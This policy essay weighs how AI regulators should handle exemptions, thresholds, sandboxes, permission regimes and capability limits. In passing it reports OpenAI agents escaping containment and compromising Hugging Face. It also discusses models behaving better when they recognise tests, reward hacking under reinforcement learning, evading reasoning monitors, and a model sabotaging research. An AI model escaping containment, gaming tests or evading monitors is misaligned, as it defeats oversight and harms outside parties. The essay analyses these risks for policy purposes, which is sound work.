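Schuett and colleagues think lawmakers can already specify what information developers should report, but they would leave open how developers prevent misuse. A standards body could still set a required level of resistance to jailbreaking without saying how to achieve it. Setting only the level is a good way to reduce the need for exemptions, provided that everyone accepts the test used to measure resistance. If the regulator does adopt a specific rule, applications for exemptions could show whether it did so too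 early.

### What regulators learn from current exceptions

The table shows what regulators can learn from the main exemptions and scope exclusions in AI law, and from one proposal in the US Congress.

| Provision | What the developer must show | Evidence the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Computing thresholds in California and the EU | Nothing, if it is below the threshold | None from the exclusion; more if a developer seeks an EU waiver |
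| California's revenue threshold | Nothing about its models | Incident reports |
| "Similarly safe or safer" models under the EU code | That its model meets the code's definition | A comparison between models, but no new outside test |
| Research before release in the EU | Nothing | None from the exclusion |
| Open-weight models in the US federal review | Nothing | None before release |
| EU regulatory sandboxes | That it followed an agreed plan | A report on the trial |
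| Waivers under the proposed SANDBOX Act | That the benefits outweigh the risks | The company's own reports |

#### Computing and revenue thresholds

Thresholds are easy to administer because nobody has to judge applications for exemption. In the ten-developer example, a scope exclusion that left out only the two developers with high costs would produce a total of 48. This is less than the 56 from correct exemptions, because the excluded developers do nothing, but much better than the lax rule. If the exclusion also left out three ordinary developers, the total would fall to 30 and the advantage over the lax rule would disappear.

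Lawmakers therefore need to know whether the threshold is at the right level, but excluded companies have little reason to tell them. California's SB 53 partly solves this problem. Frontier developers below its revenue threshold must still report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A series of serious incidents at smaller companies would suggest that the threshold was too high. However, the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote covers only large developers, so smaller ones have less to fear if they don't report.

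If developers have to give the EU's AI Office facts about their models to support a waiver request, the office could learn which kinds of model are less dangerous than their training compute suggests, and then improve the threshold. It would learn much less about dangerous models below the threshold, because their developers have no reason to apply for a waiver.

#### Models similar to earlier ones

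The EU code's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models relies on a comparison with an earlier model, so a developer needs some evidence to use it. But the exception removes the independent test most likely to show that the comparison was wrong.

The AI Office could deal with this by having outsiders test a random sample of the models for which developers use the exception. If several models in the sample were much more dangerous than their developers had thought, the office would know that the definition was too loose. Developers should also compare each new model with one that outsiders have tested. Otherwise small changes could add up. If each of five versions were 5% more capable than the last, the fifth would be almost 28% more capable than the original.

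Sacks wanted a similar limit on the American review. He wrote that the executive order should cover only models with a meaningful leap in cyber capabilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, not "incremental version numbers". The principle is sensible, but companies choose their own version numbers, so someone has to test a model to find out whether it makes such a leap.

#### Research before release

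The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion lets researchers try many small ideas without paperwork. It is less suitable for a very capable model inside a large company, because a model can cause harm before its release. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed happened during training, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

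The EU code fills part of this gap by requiring signatories to protect unreleased models from thieves and insiders, and to guard against a model copying itself out of the company. California collects more direct evidence by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The state can therefore learn about such risks without making developers get permission for each experiment.

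#### Open-weight models

On 4 August 2026, the White House told leading AI companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the exclusion covered Chinese models, some of which rivalled the best American ones. According to Xinhua, open models might face review later if their capabilities improved sharply.

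Supporters of open models, such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that such models help AI develop over the long term and make it more secure. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of its approval. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

Huang's argument may be a good reason to permit open models, but it doesn't justify excluding them from a test. How a company distributes a model does not determine how well the model can hack. The fast pace of the technology is a reason to update the test often, and that reason applies equally to the closed models the programme covers.

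Officials can still get some of the information they lose through this exclusion by downloading an open model and testing it, but only once everyone else can download it too. The government could use the results to decide whether to review the developer's next model, but it could not recall copies of the one already released.

### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which companies try new products under supervision, with some protection from the usual rules or penalties. Sandboxes most closely match the idea that regulators should learn from exemptions.

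Under Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, a company and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing an AI system before it reaches the market. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it will not face administrative fines for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. The authority writes an exit report on what happened and what it learned, but the public sees the report only if both sides agree.

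The sandboxes are a better basis for improving rules than a simple exclusion, because an official watches the trial and records the result. But they give small companies priority, so they may produce more evidence about recruitment software than about frontier models. Publishing a short account of each trial, without trade secrets, would help other authorities avoid repeating failed experiments.

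US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (2025) in September 2025. The bill would let companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver of federal agency rules that impede an AI product. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* says this would help lawmakers keep regulation up to date. It cites Utah's sandbox, which covers all industries, and financial sandboxes in more than fifty countries.

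A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for up to ten years in total. The agency whose rule would be waived would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If it missed the deadline, the director of the White House office would presume it had no objection. The director could also overturn an agency's refusal on appeal.

These waivers would be easier to get than the exemptions that American regulators grant in aviation or workplace safety. An applicant would have to explain how the benefits outweighed the risks, but would not have to show that its method was as safe as following the rule. The benefits could include jobs and greater efficiency for the applicant's own business, even though other people might bear the risks.

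The director could also apply for a waiver, and anyone could then ask to use it. Such a waiver would be more like a suspension of the rule than relief for an unusual case. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The director's power to apply supports that criticism, although agencies could still refuse a waiver and companies would have to sign an agreement on reducing the risks.

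The bill does require evidence. A company would report on risks, incidents and benefits three times during the first two years, and would have to disclose within 72 hours any incident that caused harm. Each year the director would tell Congress which rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them.

This evidence would be much better for detecting common problems than rare disasters. Suppose 20 companies each operated under a waiver for two years without a serious accident. That record would still be compatible with each company having about a 7% risk of a serious accident per year. The companies would also write their own reports, and the bill does not require a comparison with similar companies that followed the rule. Congress would hear every year about rules that seemed unnecessary, but the bill does not ask the director to look for rules that proved too weak.

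The immediate effect on frontier developers would be small, because the waivers would cover federal agencies' rules and would not release a company from SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. The waivers would matter more if Congress created a federal AI regulator, since developers could then ask for waivers of its safety rules.

The bill was still a proposal in February 2026, when the AGORA database collected its text (*S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*, 2025). In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, Cruz will have to introduce it again, and his party will be in the minority.

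## How does the choice change when the harm could be catastrophic?

A developer should need permission to depart from a rule when doing so could cause a catastrophe, because comply or explain relies on people to correct a bad decision later. This assumes that the rule makes a catastrophe less likely and that the regulator can answer in time. If the rule is out of date or the regulator has too few staff, requiring permission can leave the public less safe than relying on the developer's own judgement would.

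### Why correction afterwards can fail

Shareholders of the supermarket chain Morrisons could still correct its board after losing money, but some mistakes with AI can't be fixed afterwards. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once a user has copied instructions for making a pathogen, or a thief has stolen the model's weights, the developer can't take them back. The duty to explain may still discourage a bad decision in advance, as Holden Karnofsky saw at Anthropic. If it doesn't, readers' objections can only help prevent later disasters.

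When a developer's mistake harms outsiders, they may have no power to correct it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development only after the break-in.

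Lawsuits by outsiders work poorly for very large harms. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it did, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. A frontier developer probably knows more about its model than any official does, which favours liability. The factors of ability to pay and likelihood of being sued favour regulation. After a pandemic, for example, victims might never learn which model, if any, had helped the attacker.

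According to Shavell (2005), people who could cause more harm than they can pay for take part in dangerous activities too often and too carelessly, because they can't lose more than they own. One possible remedy is to bar anyone whose assets fall below a set minimum, but this would be very crude for frontier AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026, in what UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) calls the largest initial public offering in history, and that would cover about 8% of a $1 trillion loss.

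In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), regulation doesn't reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability doesn't because companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. A permission regime therefore has to give the regulator access to what the developer knows, which is a good reason to make the developer justify its request for permission.

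### A billion-dollar departure

Suppose departing from a rule would earn a developer $1 billion but might cause a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. If the departure raises the probability of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the world's expected loss equals the developer's $1 billion gain. But a developer that can lose only $100 billion before it goes bankrupt would break even at an increase of 1 percentage point, ten times higher.

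| Added probability of disaster | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the developer | Who gains from the departure, on average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $0.5 billion | $0.05 billion | The developer, by more than others lose |
| 0.5% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | The developer, by much less than others lose |
| 2% | $20 billion | $2 billion | Nobody |

Between 0.1% and 1%, an honest and well-informed developer that cares only about its own money would depart from the rule, even though the world would be worse off. The developer has made no mistake about its own interests, so better explanations wouldn't change its decision, and someone else has to be able to refuse the departure.

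The $1 trillion figure is arbitrary, and no sum of money can compensate people who have died. If the loss were $10 trillion, the world's break-even point would fall to 0.01%, while the developer's would stay at 1%.

Small risks also add up. If developers make fifty departures that each carry an independent 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. Keeping the total at 1% would require limiting the risk of each departure to about 0.02%. Under comply or explain, readers judge one explanation at a time and nobody is responsible for the total. A regulator that grants exemptions can track the total and become stricter as it rises.

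It is very hard to show that a risk is this small. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that it survives *n* attempts is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Four hundred clean trials would show only that the rate is below about 0.75%. The developer would also have to estimate how often a failure causes a disaster.

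The trials must also resemble real use. Testers may be less skilled than real attackers, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Getting a model to design a dangerous virus shows that it can, but if testers fail, more skilled ones might still succeed.

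When neither side can show whether the risk is above or below 0.1%, the burden of proof decides the outcome. A developer that can't prove a disaster is unlikely may still be able to limit its size, for example by giving the model only to a few vetted customers and keeping the weights on its own servers. Regulators should give developers a lot of credit for such limits, because they are easier to check than a very small probability.

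### The case for letting developers decide

Critics of a permission regime can accept all this arithmetic but object that it assumes the rule is safe. The risk under the rule has to be compared with the risk under the departure, and higher stakes increase the harm from wrongly refusing a departure as well as from wrongly approving one. Suppose a rule requires an old safeguard that leaves a 0.3% risk of a $1 trillion disaster, and a developer has a new one that leaves a 0.1% risk. If the regulator refuses the departure, the expected loss is $2 billion higher than if it had approved it.

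AI rules do go out of date quickly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says these include models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, and said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

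However, comply or explain would not reliably expose this kind of obsolescence. Developers have a reason to complain about an outdated rule that burdens them, but not about one that fails to cover them. Anthropic spoke up at some competitive disadvantage to itself, and a regulator can't count on developers to do that. The regulator needs its own measurements and the power to change a rule for all developers.

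If the developer can't use the old and new safeguards together, the regulator should compare them quickly. The developer shouldn't choose between them alone, because it may prefer the new one partly to save money.

Delay also deprives outsiders of benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine, science and reducing poverty. If an earlier release were worth $4 billion to other people as well as $1 billion to the developer, the world's break-even point would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. A selfish developer ignores these benefits to outsiders, just as it ignores harm to them.

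Whether to wait also depends on how good the missing test is. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the risk is 0.5%, a test that catches nine out of ten dangerous models avoids an expected loss of $4.5 billion, which justifies a month's delay costing $1 billion. A test that catches only one in ten avoids an expected loss of $0.5 billion, so a regulator that insists on it would impose a delay that costs more than it saves.

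Delaying a release by a month usually postpones its benefits without destroying them. But people who would have received a treatment that month may die, which is also irreversible, so a regulator should take evidence of such benefits seriously. A developer that cites future cures should still have to show how the release would bring them sooner.

The last objection is that a developer that stops alone may let others take the lead. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for abandoning its implied promise to pause. Caution does seem to weaken a developer's competitive position. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post about Anthropic, reports Amodei's remark that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost the company a significant part of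 its lead. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning that its latest six-week delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

This objection is much stronger against a company's voluntary promise than against a law. If every American developer must wait for the same test, none falls behind another by waiting. According to UA.News, Amodei now argues that only legislation can ensure widespread compliance.

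Foreign rivals are the remaining concern. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. They benefit from training on the outputs of American models and copying techniques that others have already proved. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Restricting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, though probably not eliminate it.

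These are one analyst's estimates, and holding a model back doesn't stop a spy from stealing it. Even so, a month's wait for a biology test looks acceptable for a country with a six-month lead. It looks much worse to a company whose nearest American rival is a few weeks behind, so developers can sincerely exaggerate how much their own delays would harm the country.

### Exemptions that depend on rivals

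A regulator could give a developer an exemption if a rival had already released a similar model without the required safeguard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for this in their own frameworks. How reasonable such an exemption is depends on the kind of risk.

Suppose a rival's model already creates a 0.1% risk that a terrorist will use AI to cause a disaster. A second model with the same abilities may raise this only to 0.11%, because most terrorists who would use the second could have used the first. The added 0.01% has an expected cost of $100 million, much less than the $1 billion the developer gains. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, the rival's carelessness doesn't justify taking the same risk, since each model can escape separately. Ten developers that each add an independent 0.1% risk create a total risk of about 1%.

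Even for misuse, the regulator should first ask whether it can restrict the rival. If it has authority over both companies, exempting the developer rewards the rival for breaking the rule. An exemption makes more sense if the rival is abroad or has published weights that nobody can recall. The regulator should then verify what the rival's model can do, because the developer seeking the exemption has an interest in overstating it. The exemption should cover only the abilities that the rival's model already offers, and should end if that model becomes unavailable.

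Promises to be careful can also depend on rivals. In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every competitor did the same. Tech Trenches overstates the problem when it says the company will never have to keep this pledge because one competitor will always refuse, but the odds of agreement are poor. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. A law removes the need for every developer to agree, at least within one country.

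### OpenAI's capability limits and Kaplan's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. To pass the first, developers would mainly have to show that they could monitor their models.

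This reverses the order used in comply or explain, because the developer has to provide its evidence before it goes further. The limits would also apply to development, so they could address dangers that arise before a model's release. But the statement doesn't give a figure for the first limit, set a penalty for crossing it or say who would judge the evidence. If a regulator judged the safeguards, this would be a binding rule with conditions fixed in advance, but if each developer judged its own, it would be a self-written framework that includes a limit shared by all developers.

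Altman and Brockman prefer perplexity as a measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which they call the loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea eight days earlier. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports his warning that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that monitoring might not keep up. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. One milestone he suggests for passing a limit is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

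Perplexity has advantages over computing power, the measure in current laws. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that much of the speed-up in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on perplexity can catch these gains, which a limit on the number of operations misses. A developer can also measure perplexity during pretraining, the first stage of training, before the model has acquired most of its practical skills.

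Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

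| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score at the expense of the task or pursue the wrong goals. If that happened, a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe could make one more likely, as critics of rigid rules fear.

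Kaplan has some evidence for this worry. Anthropic's automated tests gave its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5, a misalignment score of 3.19, and its largest, Fable 5.2, a better score of 2.67. More pretraining may therefore make models better behaved. But Kaplan acknowledges that models are also getting better at recognising tests, so the larger ones may have behaved well only because they recognised these.

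Comparing companies is difficult too. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes its loss per token look lower. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700, the one that divides it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.7 per token, and the one that divides it into 1,400 has a loss of 0.5. Measuring loss per character on the same texts would fix most of this problem, but someone would have to keep those texts out of every developer's training data.

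Kaplan would combine several measures: benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and data on how much AI is speeding up research. He would also place outside auditors inside companies and add a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. This mix is harder to game than loss alone, but the measures will sometimes disagree, as they do about GPT-4.5 and o3.

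A cautious rule would apply the limit as soon as any one measure reached it, but this would cause more false alarms. If four independent measures each had a 10% chance of a false alarm, at least one would go off about 34% of the time. That may be acceptable if a false alarm leads to a two-week review, but not if it stops a company for a year. The limit should therefore trigger a quick examination first, and a longer halt only if the examiners find a problem.

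### Combining the regimes

A regulator can choose a regime for each norm by asking whether anyone could undo the harm from a bad departure, whether the people at risk could respond to an explanation, and whether the developer could pay for the damage. If all three answers are yes, comply or explain is enough. It would suit norms about the format of a report, the make-up of a board committee or how often a company publishes its test results.

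At the other extreme, a law can set a minimum that nobody may waive. A sensible minimum might require an independent check for catastrophic abilities before release, protection of model weights from theft, and the ability to shut a model down. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a much stricter bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban would have no exemptions, but officials would still have to use the same imperfect tests to decide which models it covered.

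The minimum should state a result rather than a method, because a required method will go out of date and developers will still have to follow it. A law could require an independent check for biological dangers and let the regulator decide which test counts. The regulator could then replace a bad test for all developers at once without excusing any of them from the check.

Some departures fall between the two because they could contribute to a catastrophe but still leave the minimum in place, such as using a new kind of filter or testing a model in stages. The developer should get approval before making them. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes a related power in Amodei's proposals for federal law, which would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Amodei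 would also keep existing liability, so a company that complied with the law could still have to pay for harm caused by carelessness.

The details of such a power matter. Before Amodei's essay, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised it, partly because it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. If officials must prove a danger before they can block a model, the burden of proof falls on the public again, even though the law looks like a permission regime.

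Every approval should have an expiry date. It should end sooner if the developer changes the model substantially or if new evidence contradicts the developer's case. NASA's repeated waivers before the Challenger accident show why renewal should require fresh evidence.

Delay can also be a safeguard. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successor. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes a longer wait before companies use a model for AI research, with a best guess of about nine months after training ends. That would give outsiders much more time to find a dangerous flaw before the model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. But if the model had no such flaw, the longer wait would needlessly delay research for much longer.

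Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which does not apply to work on safety and alignment. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work counts as safety. This objection is sound because a better method of training a model to follow instructions can improve both safety and capabilities. An outside evaluator could classify the doubtful projects. Otherwise, a sensible exclusion could grow until the wait covered very little.

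Finally, some emergencies leave no time to request an exemption. US aviation rules let a pilot deviate from any flight rule as far as an in-flight emergency requires, and the FAA can demand a written report afterwards. A similar provision for AI should cover only actions that reduce risk. If attackers find a way around a filter, for example, the developer should be free to install a repair, restrict the model or shut it down without waiting for a required test, and should report what it did within a day. It should never be able to use the provision to release a more capable model, even if its executives consider a rival's launch an emergency.

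### Can regulators decide in time?

Existing exemption procedures are too slow for AI companies. The FAA's notice period is 120 days, and the typical wait at OSHA is a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. A developer releasing models at that pace would have to file its petition two releases ahead, before it knew what the model could do.

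The regulator may not need many staff. Suppose five developers each release a model every 48 days, making 38 releases a year between them, and a team of eight specialists takes six weeks to examine each case. If developers ask to depart from the rules for a quarter of these releases, two teams could handle the requests. If every release needed approval, as under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would need about five teams, or 40 people. In practice it would need more, because several companies may launch in the same week and some cases will take much longer.

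It is harder to find 40 people who can spot the weak step in a developer's argument than to pay them. AI companies are also speeding up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Outside evaluators who already work inside a company could save weeks, because they would know the model before a request arrived. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help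 others go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a departure from the rules needs to see them.

Developers and regulators can also settle part of a case early. A developer could submit its testing plan and its proposed substitute while the model was in training, so the regulator would have only the results to judge at the end. The regulator could publish standard conditions for common requests, such as a limited release while an evaluator has a backlog, and keep its best people for unusual ones.

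The law must still specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. The proposed SANDBOX Act treats an agency's silence as consent. Silence should mean refusal when a departure could cause a catastrophe, because otherwise a shortage of staff would turn the permission regime back into comply or explain. Developers would then bear the burden of an understaffed regulator, as two companies in the ten-developer example bore the burden of a strict rule without exemptions. The law could reduce that burden by charging developers a fee to pay for examiners and by letting developers appeal to a senior official who must decide within days.
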